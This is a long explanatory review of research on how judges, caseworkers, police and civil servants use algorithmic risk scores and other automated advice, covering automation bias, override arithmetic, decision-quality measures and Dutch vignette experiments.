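# How officials use automated advice, and what it does to the quality of government decisions

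## What automated advice is and what a good decision means

Automated advice in government is computer output that an official sees before making a decision, such as a risk score, a flag on a file or a draft letter. The system is a decision aid because the official keeps the power to decide. Courts, welfare offices, police forces, armies and ministries use such aids. Researchers study how much weight officials give the advice and whether it makes their decisions better or worse.

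Bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, are an example of officials using automated advice. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature, which costs nothing, or to require a cash deposit. In a trial that began in 2017, court staff gave the judge a printout in roughly half the cases. It contained three risk scores from the Public Safety Assessment (a formula that uses criminal history and age), a recommendation of signature or cash, and the record behind the scores. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, sometimes a defence lawyer's word on the person's job and family, and sometimes more information from the prosecutor. The law also required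 the judge to consider ties to the community, which the scores leave out.

The recommendation on that printout reflects local policy as well as a prediction. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that a matrix turns the scores into a colour, from green for the least restrictive release to red for the most restrictive, and that local courts, prosecutors and public defenders jointly choose the recommendation for each combination of scores. The same person could therefore get different advice in two counties. A judge who rejects the advice may doubt the prediction, or may accept the prediction but disagree with the county about how much risk to tolerate.

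### What the official has to check

A risk score ranks people by the estimated chance of a later event, such as missing a court date. An official can't check the score against the event, which has not happened yet, but can check the inputs, such as whether an old conviction really belongs to this person, and look for facts outside the formula. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports an input error in a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault made database queries wrongly return zeros, so hotline workers saw some wrong scores. An explanation of the score may not help much. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only so far as they let a person verify the answer. Anyone can check a highlighted path through a maze in seconds, but a list of the factors behind a reoffending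 score gives a judge no similar way to verify it.

A flag selects cases for attention. The Allegheny tool produced flags as well as scores. It rated each call from 1 to 20, and if any child's score for future removal from the home reached 18, the call became a "mandatory screen-in", which a worker could leave uninvestigated only with a supervisor's approval. An official using flags has to ask whether the flagged case deserves attention and whether some unflagged case does too. The second check is easy to miss if, for example, a fraud unit opens only the files that a system selects, because nobody would look at the others.

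Text from a language model (a system such as ChatGPT that answers questions and drafts text) needs the most varied checking. An official can quickly look up a cited statute, but must read a long case file to find out what a summary of it left out, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A draft may also change the opinions of the person who edits it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a chatbot's help with writing moved both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions towards those the model suggested. The participants were not officials drafting decisions, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to officials.

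### Where advice turns into automation

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) distinguishes fully automatic decisions, such as a spam filter moving a message out of the inbox, from partly automatic ones, which a human makes with an algorithm's help. Some legal rules depend on this distinction. In practice, the difference depends on whether anyone checks the algorithm's output. The paper quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" what the algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise, and adds that some may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. A clerk who has full legal power to reject the advice but only ninety seconds for each file may produce exactly the same results as the system would alone.

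High agreement with the system does not show whether officials are checking its advice. Officials who agree with it in 98 cases out of 100 may be accepting the advice without checking, or may be checking each case and finding the advice sound. To tell which, someone has to find cases where the advice was wrong and count how often the official noticed. Human oversight (a requirement that a person can check, correct or stop what the system produces) does little good if officials rarely notice wrong advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) predicts that they rarely will, and cites police who followed wrong advice that they were free to reject. The Allegheny workers did better. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they followed the tool less often when the score on the screen was wrong.

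### Terms for how people use advice

Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than the other available evidence justifies. It produces two kinds of error. One is acting on wrong advice, as when a benefits officer stops a payment because the system reports undeclared earnings, although payslips in the file show there were none. The other is missing a problem the system failed to flag, for example when a hotline worker closes a call about a bruised child because no warning appeared. An official who follows wrong advice is not showing automation bias if no other available evidence gave reason to doubt it.

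Algorithm aversion is the rejection of advice from an algorithm that the same official would have accepted from a person. A probation officer shows it if they stop reading risk scores after one serious error but would forgive a colleague the same error. Low reliance on an algorithm is not enough to show aversion, because the official may discount human advice too. In an experiment that *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises, 70 national security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than 301 laypeople did, but they heavily discounted any advice they received, which looks more like confidence in their own judgement than a dislike of algorithms. Laypeople can also give algorithmic advice more weight than equivalent human advice, which is usually called algorithm appreciation (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026).

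Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it agrees with what the official already believes, including stereotypes. Dutch police officers did something similar in the experiment behind *'Just like I thought'*, where they trusted and followed a mock predictive policing system when its recommendation matched their own intuition. This pattern is hard to see in overall figures, because an officer who accepts some advice and rejects some can look balanced even when the advice changes none of their decisions.

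An override is any decision that departs from the system's recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. For example, an Allegheny supervisor overrides the system by letting a worker close a call marked for mandatory investigation. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, as when a caseworker acts on a sound fraud alert but dismisses one that rests on a mistaken identity.

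In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. The table shows shares of all trials; the top row was calculated by subtraction.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant followed it | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Participant overrode it | 20.8% | 9.7% |

Appropriate reliance is the sum of 54.2 and 9.7, or 63.9%. A participant who followed every recommendation without reading it would have reached 75%, so the overrides did more harm than good here. Because blindly following any fairly accurate system also produces a high total, the two columns need to be read separately. Between two of the experiment's conditions, participants' adherence to correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, with no detectable change in how often they overrode wrong advice, which means they followed more advice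 but did not get better at telling good advice from bad.

Many experiments record only how much people change their first answer after seeing advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures: the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer to the one advised, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they shift towards it. If a caseworker first puts a risk at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 30%, the weight is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.25. Neither measure shows whether the change was wise. Questionnaires about trust are even less informative because, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. The reverse also happens in child welfare, where a worker may trust a high risk score completely and still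 leave a call uninvestigated, because the decision depends on more than risk.

The words "right" and "wrong" raise a further difficulty. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications that are identical on paper and receive identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice was appropriate for the first loan but not the second, though no lender could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person had good reason to expect the system to do better than they would themselves. That seems fairer to someone who must decide before the outcome is known. But it requires a decent estimate of both the system's error rate and the person's, which a single judge is poorly placed to make.

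### Measuring the quality of decisions

People can also rely on advice equally well and still make decisions of different quality. In another example from Fok and Weld, two people are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. Both get advice that is right only 10% of the time, but they can verify it perfectly. They accept every correct recommendation and solve the remaining cases themselves, which makes them right 82% and 55% of the time. Their reliance is equally good, so judging their decisions requires some other measure, and every candidate measure misses something.

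Later outcomes are the most obvious candidate. Did the released person come back to court? The misclassification rate counts both kinds of mistake, needless interventions and missed ones. Write *D* = 1 when the judge requires cash, and *Y* = 1 when the person would fail to appear if released on a signature. The rate is then

P(*D* = 1, *Y* = 0) + P(*D* = 0, *Y* = 1).

Court records supply the second term but not the first, because nobody sees what a person who got cash bail would have done if released on a signature. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

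Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a randomised trial gets round part of it. A little algebra turns the rate into

P(*D* = 1) + 2 × P(*D* = 0, *Y* = 1) − P(*Y* = 1),

where only the last term is unknown. If chance decides which cases come with advice, that term is the same in both groups and cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The trial can thus show whether advice reduced mistakes without ever revealing how many mistakes the judge makes. It works only if the advice affects the arrested person's conduct through the judge's decision and in no other way, so the person must not know whether the judge saw a score.

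Even a perfect record of outcomes includes only those that someone chose to record. The formula above also gives a needless demand for cash the same weight as a missed court date. Whether they deserve equal weight is a policy question that data cannot settle.

Researchers can judge decisions without waiting for outcomes by checking whether experts agree with them. A panel of senior officials decides the same files again, and researchers compare the answers. But the panel sees only the written file and does not hear the person speak, and it may share the profession's habitual mistakes. If its members have seen the system's advice, they are no longer an independent check on it.

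Reversal on appeal carries a court's authority, but it covers only the decisions that someone contests. People without money, time or a lawyer often let a bad decision stand. Errors in a person's favour rarely surface, since a claimant who receives too much has no reason to complain. A low reversal rate may mean that decisions are careful, that claimants are discouraged from appealing, or that the appeal body reviews only the procedure and not the facts.

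Consistency, the principle that two people in the same position should get the same result, is an attractive measure because it can be checked without knowing the right answer. It is also the measure most likely to make an automated system look better than it is. A fixed formula gives the same output for the same inputs, so officials who simply obey it will become more consistent even if the formula is wrong about everybody. Consistency also depends on which cases count as alike. Two defendants with identical records may differ in a fact that matters under the statute but is missing from the formula.

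### Correct decisions that are still bad ones

These measures mostly concern whether the official reached the right result, but public officials owe people more than that. Suppose a judge demands cash bail solely because the printout recommends it, and the person would have fled if released. The prediction was correct, but the decision was still unlawful if the statute told the judge to weigh community ties and the judge did not. A judge may also follow the law, weigh everything, release someone for good reasons, and see that person arrested again a month later.

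Reasons matter in their own right because the person affected by a decision needs something specific to dispute. They can dispute "you missed two court dates last year" in a way that they can't dispute "you scored five out of six." When a machine drafts the reasons, they may read well but not be the ones the official acted on.

Decisions can be unfair even when the advice treats everyone alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* discusses experiments by Green and Chen, which found that a risk score can also change how heavily people weigh risk against the other factors they are meant to consider, which may defeat a policy's aims even as predictions become more accurate.

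### What each kind of evidence can answer

Laboratory and survey experiments can test whether people tell good advice from bad, because the researcher controls the advice and usually knows the right answer. Their weakness is that the participants are often novices, as in 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Field trials randomly supply advice in some real cases and withhold it in others, so they can address the more practical question of whether the aid changed decisions and outcomes in a particular office.

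Where nobody will run such a trial, researchers use administrative records. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe earlier work that compared cases on either side of a score threshold, places that adopted a tool at different times, or decision-makers who differ in severity and receive their cases more or less by chance. Researchers can also use records to find out who overrides the advice and in which cases, though seldom why. For language models, they can use usage logs and surveys to establish how often officials use them and for what tasks, but not whether the decisions improved. With inquiries and appeal judgments, they can trace a single wrong decision through everyone who handled it, but they can't estimate how common such failures are, because these sources start from failures.

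## Theory: when advice should help, and why people misuse it

A decision aid improves an official's decisions if it corrects more mistakes than it causes. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, sets out a simple framework for where both come from.

### Recorded facts, further facts and noise

Let *Y* stand for the event at issue, such as a missed court date. The system predicts *Y* from recorded facts *X*, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge has *X* too, plus further facts *U* that nobody entered into the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. The judge's prediction also picks up noise, ε, meaning things that affect the judge but reveal little or nothing about risk, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. The two predictions are then

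system: *f*(*X*)  judge: *g*(*X*, *U*, ε),

where *f* and *g* are the ways in which each turns information into a prediction. The same file always produces the same score, whereas two judges, or one judge on two days, may read it differently. Advice can therefore help because the system is consistent, and overrides can help because the official knows *U*.

Consistency may improve decisions a good deal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate judges' bail decisions instead of predicting crime. Following the model would have reduced crime more than the judges did. One plausible reading is that the model kept the judges' usual way of weighing recorded facts and dropped whatever varied from case to case, including both noise and *U*. If so, removing the noise helped more than losing *U* hurt.

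Officials who have access to *U* also may not use it well. In a bail experiment that the same review describes, a rule with only two factors best explained how 75.5% of participants decided. Officials also can't easily tell *U* from noise. In this framework, for example, remorse is a useful fact and demeanour is noise, but a judge perceives remorse mostly through demeanour. *U* is safest to use when it bears directly on the score. If a score is high because of three missed court dates, and the defence lawyer produces hospital records for all three, the judge has a checkable reason to doubt the score.

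Noise can affect how people judge the advice as well as the case. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, some participants saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. They followed the overall advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% in both cases.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than people, and whether people decide better with it. A tool can predict well, and better than people, without improving their decisions.

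### The arithmetic of overrides

Take a yes-or-no decision with a right answer. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right recommendations that the official follows, and *b* the share of wrong ones that the official overrides. The official decides correctly by following right advice or overriding wrong advice, so

accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose the system is right 85% of the time (*p* = 0.85), and the official follows 95% of its right recommendations (*a* = 0.95) and overrides 20% of its wrong ones (*b* = 0.20). In 2,000 cases, the system gives 1,700 right recommendations and 300 wrong ones. The official follows 1,615 of the right ones and overrides 60 of the wrong ones, making 1,675 correct decisions, or 83.75%. An official who is right 75% of the time unaided would make 1,500 correct decisions, so the aid helps considerably. But following every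 recommendation would produce 1,700 correct decisions, 25 more than the official made, because the official's 145 overrides corrected 60 errors and introduced 85.

The formula can be rearranged to show this directly:

accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)*b* − *p*(1 − *a*).

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) uses the same kind of split, between the result of carrying out the recommendations directly and the gain or loss from people's departures. Overrides pay only if the gain exceeds the loss, which means

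*b* > (1 − *a*)*p* / (1 − *p*).

In this example, the official would have to catch about 28% of the wrong recommendations to improve on the system's accuracy, but catches only 20%. Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. That becomes harder as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right recommendations to override by mistake. If *p* rises to 0.95 and the official still overrides 5% of right recommendations, *b* has to exceed 95%. Once *p* passes about 0.952, an official who overrides 5% of right recommendations would do worse than one who follows every recommendation, even if the first official caught every error.

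Dividing both sides by (1 − *a*) gives a version that is easier to apply to a single case:

*b* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*).

The left side is how many times likelier the official is to override a wrong recommendation than a right one. In the example this ratio is four, which is below the break-even point of 5.7. The break-even point rises to 19 at *p* = 0.95 and to 99 at *p* = 0.99. The same test applies to evidence. Hospital records justify an override only if evidence of that kind turns up more than 5.7 times as often when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right.

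Being able to spot bad advice is therefore not enough to make overrides worthwhile. The Allegheny hotline workers whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied followed erroneous scores less often, but that alone does not show that their overrides did more good than harm. The used-car buyers overrode 39% of wrong recommendations and 28% of right ones, a ratio of 1.4, which is well below the 3 they needed.

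The override rate alone is even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow its recommendations 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

In the example, the team does better than the person alone but worse than the system alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two problems that can both look like too little reliance on the system in such cases. The official may misjudge how often the system is right, in which case telling them its accuracy may help. Or they may know its accuracy and still misjudge when to follow it.

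Raees and Papangelis would not call it appropriate reliance when an official who can't tell good advice from bad follows all of it, because the official is only complying. For Fok and Weld, the system having a better record than the official can be reason enough to follow it, even without information about the particular case. Fok and Weld seem right if only accuracy matters. But an official who always defers corrects no errors, so an agency can't count that official's review as a safeguard.

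### What this means for more accurate systems

When a system is very accurate, even a few needless overrides can cancel the benefit of human review. If its recommendations are right 95% of the time (*p* = 0.95), an official who catches 20% of its errors breaks even by wrongly overriding about 1% of its right recommendations. A general invitation to second-guess such a system will probably make decisions less accurate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reports that, on most of the evidence, giving people the power to override does not improve outcomes. Needless overrides are one possible reason, even when reviewers are competent.

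The official's skill may also change as the system improves. If developers raise *p* by adding facts that only the official used to know, such as a recent job loss, those facts move from *U* to *X* and the official has less extra information for catching the remaining errors. But officials who learn that a system has become more accurate may stop overriding it on weak grounds, which raises *a*.

Human oversight of accurate systems can still be useful, because *p* is an average. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time overall but only 20% of the time in the few files that a database fault has corrupted. An official who can recognise those files should override every recommendation in them, and would then be right in 80% of them. Reviewers of an accurate system may therefore do best to look for signs that it has broken down in a particular group of cases, rather than decide every case again.

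### What the formula leaves out

A high *p* can be misleading when the event is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending will be right more than 95% of the time. By the arithmetic above, officials should almost never override that model, even though it identifies no reoffenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review of six pretrial tools that measured how well each one separates people who go on to fail from people who do not. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, the tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. If a tool of that quality had a very high *p*, this would probably reflect the rarity of the event more than the tool's ability to separate the two groups.

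Like the misclassification rate, the formula counts every error equally. Suppose the 60 errors corrected in the example were benefit payments that the system would have stopped wrongly, and the 85 added errors were small overpayments that the office could recover. The overrides lower accuracy but may still prevent more harm than they cause. The two harms are equal if a corrected error is about 1.4 times as bad as an added one.

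Officials may disagree about how serious each kind of error is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute differences between lenient and severe judges partly to preferences between kinds of error, and say that choosing a cut-off for "high risk" is a value judgment. The formula may therefore count a decision as a mistake when the judge only disagrees with local policy.

Some decisions aren't mainly predictions. A sentencing judge may depart from a risk recommendation for reasons of deterrence or retribution. The formula also leaves out the official's duties to weigh each case and give reasons.

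### Attention under workload

People misuse advice both by ignoring it when it is right and by following it when it is wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that quiz teams with AI help failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These percentages have different bases, so they do not show that teams ignored good advice twice as often as they followed bad advice, and officials may behave differently from quiz players. Still, an explanation of misuse has to account for both errors.

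In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments with automated systems and explained both problems mainly by attention. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention and they check the automated system's work less. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They concluded that automation bias also affects experts, that it affects teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

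In a fraud case, this means the payslips that contradict the flag are in the file, but the caseworker doesn't open them. As caseloads rise, *b* should fall while *a* stays high. Busy caseworkers should also miss more problems that the system did not flag. They should catch errors that show on the first page more often than errors that take twenty minutes of reading to find. A second signature will do little if the colleague who signs is just as busy and sees the same flag. The clearest prediction is that the same official will catch more errors in a quiet week than in a busy one.

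Checking less can also be a sensible use of time. Suppose a full check takes twenty minutes and catches every error. At *p* = 0.85, a caseworker finds one error for every two and a quarter hours of checking. At *p* = 0.95, finding one takes six hours and forty minutes. A caseworker with urgent calls waiting might reasonably spend those hours on the calls instead. In that case, whoever set the caseload has in effect decided how many errors will get through.

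Workload can make advice useless as well as too influential. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Officials who must record their own full assessment and then respond to a score might have the same problem.

### Rare errors and lost practice

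Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks, where the computer runs normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Earlier experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that people can't reliably monitor for rare faults. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. Making caseworkers tick a box to confirm that they have reviewed the file may fail for the same reason.

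Bainbridge's argument about skill is probably more important for officials. People most easily recall knowledge they use often, and they build it by acting and seeing what happens. Automation takes over the easy work that used to provide this practice and leaves people with the difficult cases. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her time were relying on skills gained from years of manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills.

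She also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asking the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable. She suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators. In the arithmetic of overrides, a rise in *p* raises the *b* that officials need, while rarer errors and less practice may lower the *b* that they can achieve.

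The comparison between plants and offices has limits. A benefits officer works through files that each require a decision, so the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display may not apply. But lost practice could be worse in an office. A plant operator who misjudges a control sees the process swing out of range, whereas a judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Without such feedback, even plenty of practice may not maintain the skill.

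If lost practice is the cause, *b* should decline over months and years and should not recover in a quiet week. It should be lowest among staff who joined after the system arrived. When the system is down, the office should make worse decisions than it did before it had the system. Some evidence from the courts suggests that dependence does not always grow. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the influence of automated recommendations on sentencing in Virginia fell over time. But judges there often overrode the tool, so they had kept up the practice that Bainbridge thought operators would lose.

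Concern about skill can also lead people to reject automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She linked this to how much skill matters to people's confidence and status. An experienced probation officer might override a risk tool for similar reasons, even when its advice is good.

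### Blame for departing from the advice

An official may follow advice even after noticing that it is wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge for whom the same mistake is worse when it goes against a recommendation than when it follows one.

Let *c*₁ be the harm from jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and *c*₂ the harm from releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. A judge who cares only about these harms releases a person if the estimated risk is no higher than

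*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If a bad release is three times as harmful as a needless jailing, the cut-off is 1/4, or 25%. Now suppose that a bad release brings the judge an extra personal cost *d* if the system had recommended jail. When the judge sees that recommendation, the cut-off becomes

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*).

With *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 3 and *d* = 2, the threshold for jailing falls to 1/6, or about 17%. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 20%, after taking the recommendation into account as evidence, should go free but goes to jail, even though the judge had further information pointing towards release.

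The distortion can also favour release. If the judge faces an extra penalty of 1 for needlessly jailing someone whom the system recommended for release, the cut-off in those cases rises from 25% to 2/5, or 40%. The judge will then release a person with an estimated risk of 35%, whom they would otherwise have jailed.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the extra penalty may come from institutions, for example if departing from the recommendation triggers audits or public criticism. It may also come from psychology, because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they may measure losses relative to the recommendation. Their model shows what would happen if such penalties exist, but not how large they are in any real court.

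The model implies that blame should distort decisions most in borderline cases, since an official with strong enough evidence will still override the advice. The effect should also be greater where criticism is more likely. In child welfare, a death after someone dismissed a high score could lead to a public inquiry, whereas a needless investigation rarely attracts attention, so workers should follow high scores more often than low ones. Office rules can add to this imbalance. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to override high scores but not low ones, although De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers resisted erroneous scores even when they needed that approval.

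Protection from blame may sometimes improve decisions. Judges may already jail too many people because they fear criticism if a release goes wrong. A recommendation to release gives them a defence against that criticism, and so may bring their decisions closer to the right cut-off for jailing someone. But in an office that criticises staff for letting a computer decide, fear of blame could make officials override advice they believe is correct.

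Researchers can't easily tell these causes apart from an agency's records, because each may leave only a wrong recommendation that an official followed. They could learn more by giving officials old files with known errors, plenty of time, and a guarantee that nobody will hold them responsible for their answers. If officials still miss the errors, they may lack the necessary skill, or the files may lack the facts needed to detect them. If officials find the errors, researchers can restore time pressure and personal responsibility separately to see which one makes them follow the bad advice. The right remedy depends on the cause, since a lighter caseload will do little for an official who fears an inquiry.

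## Controlled experiments with civil servants, police and soldiers

Researchers can study how people use advice with a vignette experiment, in which participants read a short description of an invented case, see some advice and say what they would do. The researchers vary one or two details at random, such as whether the advice comes from an algorithm or a person, or whether it is right. If groups that saw different versions decide differently by more than chance would explain, the varied detail is probably the reason.

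A test for automation bias needs evidence that contradicts the advice. It also needs a comparison with human advice, because people might give a consultant's number as much weight as a computer's. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) describe three Dutch experiments they designed to include both features, which they point out were missing from earlier experiments on bail decisions.

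### The Dutch school board experiments

Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three teachers who had finished a trial year. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for expected performance. One teacher scored 4 and the others 6 and 8. The researchers told about half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores predicted performance with 95% accuracy.

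The teacher who scored 4 had the best written assessment in some versions and a mixed one in others, while a colleague with a higher score always got the negative remarks. Participants therefore had to choose between the score and the written evidence, and dismissing the teacher who scored 4 counted as following the advice. The scenario was based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite a good record.

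The first two studies, in early 2020, used members of the public, a reasonable choice because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents. The third, in February 2021, used civil servants from ministries, local government, defence and the police. In studies 2 and 3, about half the participants saw a typical Dutch surname for the lowest-scoring teacher, and the others saw "El Amrani", which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent.

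The table shows the percentage of participants who followed the score. The columns for names include only participants of Dutch descent.

| | Algorithm | Human experts | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

In the first two studies combined, citizens followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants, at 11.1% and 10.5% (odds ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.48). If 10.5% of people follow a consultant, the share who follow an algorithm could plausibly be between about 8% and 15%. That rules out a strong preference for algorithms in this task, but not a modest one. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants (odds ratio 0.54, interval 0.34 to 0.83).

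The experiments found no special deference to algorithms, but they can't show whether participants decided well, because the teachers were fictional and nobody can say which of them would have performed worst. If the score was 95% accurate, the roughly nine in ten participants who overrode it may have made a mistake. They may also have doubted the 95% figure, or thought it unfair to dismiss a well-reviewed teacher because of a score they could not check.

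### How strong the evidence of selective adherence is

VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?*, a short summary of the three experiments, reports that people deferred more to algorithms when the prediction matched a stereotype. It omits that the civil servants deferred less in those cases. The evidence from citizens is also weaker than the summary suggests. In study 2, about 47 of the 383 participants who saw the Moroccan name followed the score, compared with 35 of the 409 who saw a Dutch one. The difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). The one-sided test is legitimate because the researchers registered their prediction in advance, but the result is still borderline.

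Most of that difference came from the group with human advice. When consultants had produced the score, 12.9% of participants followed it for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% for the Dutch one. When an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both sources because the effect did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.147), but acknowledge that their sample gave this comparison limited power. The gap of one percentage point in the algorithm group is very little evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

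Another problem with the design is that the Moroccan name always belonged to the teacher with the lowest score, so a participant prejudiced against her might have dismissed her whatever her score was. To test this, the researchers would have had to give the same name to a high-scoring teacher, or hide the scores from some participants. The study gives some evidence of unequal treatment, but it can't show that people trusted the advice more because it matched a stereotype.

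Green and Chen's bail experiments, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise, are more convincing on this point. Participants followed a risk score more closely when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. Harshness towards black defendants alone can't easily explain the result for white defendants. The participants were laypeople, though, and judges who see such scores every day may respond differently.

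### Why the civil servants differed

Civil servants were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than a Dutch teacher with the same score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible reason is the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud after an algorithm used nationality to select cases. The government resigned over the scandal weeks before the survey. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when the researchers asked for an example of an algorithm in government.

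If the scandal caused the distrust of algorithms, civil servants who knew nothing about government algorithms should not have shown it. Among the 498 such civil servants, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, which is not a significant difference. This supports the explanation only weakly. So few people followed the score at all that a group of 498 is too small to rule out a real gap, and fewer still followed the algorithm than the consultants. People who had heard of government algorithms may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to the scandal, such as the kind of office they work in.

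The civil servants may instead have wanted to look fair, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also consider plausible. A panel linked to the government had invited them and, although their answers were anonymous, some may have hesitated to dismiss the only teacher with a Moroccan name. This would explain why they were less likely to dismiss her even when the score came from consultants (7.1%, against 10.7% for a teacher with a Dutch name). But it would not explain why, when every teacher had a Dutch name, fewer civil servants followed the algorithm (5.9%) than the consultants (10.7%). The scandal explains that result better, so the reluctance to follow algorithms and the leniency towards the Moroccan-Dutch teacher may have different causes.

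Professional training is another possible explanation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt it, because other research has found that trained officials discriminate too. The civil servants also differed from the citizens in age (55 on average, against 47 or 48) and education (71% had higher education, against about half). The civil servants saw only the version in which the lowest-scoring teacher had the best written assessment. The two studies therefore differ in their participants, their year and part of the task.

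A better test would put the same case to citizens and civil servants at the same time, preferably in a country that has had no such scandal. If civil servants there also favoured the minority teacher, professional training or a wish to look fair would be a more likely explanation than the scandal. Repeating the Dutch survey now would show whether any effect of the scandal has lasted.

### Advice that fits professional judgement

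*'Just like I thought'* tested how the expectations officials form from experience affect their trust in advice. 124 Dutch police officers made 294 decisions about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. Each time, they chose which of two places to help seal off, and a mock system that predicted escape routes recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place they would favour. For instance, officers said that people who rob cash machines nearly always escape by motorway in fast cars, so a place near the motorway fitted their judgement. The system recommended either the place officers favoured or the other one, at random.

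On a scale from 1 to 7, officers' trust in the advice averaged about 5.3 when it fitted their judgement and 4.9 when it did not. Each extra point of trust went with roughly 28% higher odds of following the recommendation. This second link is less certain than the first, because its confidence interval only just excludes zero and the researchers did not vary trust at random. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), explanations that combined text and pictures raised retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions.

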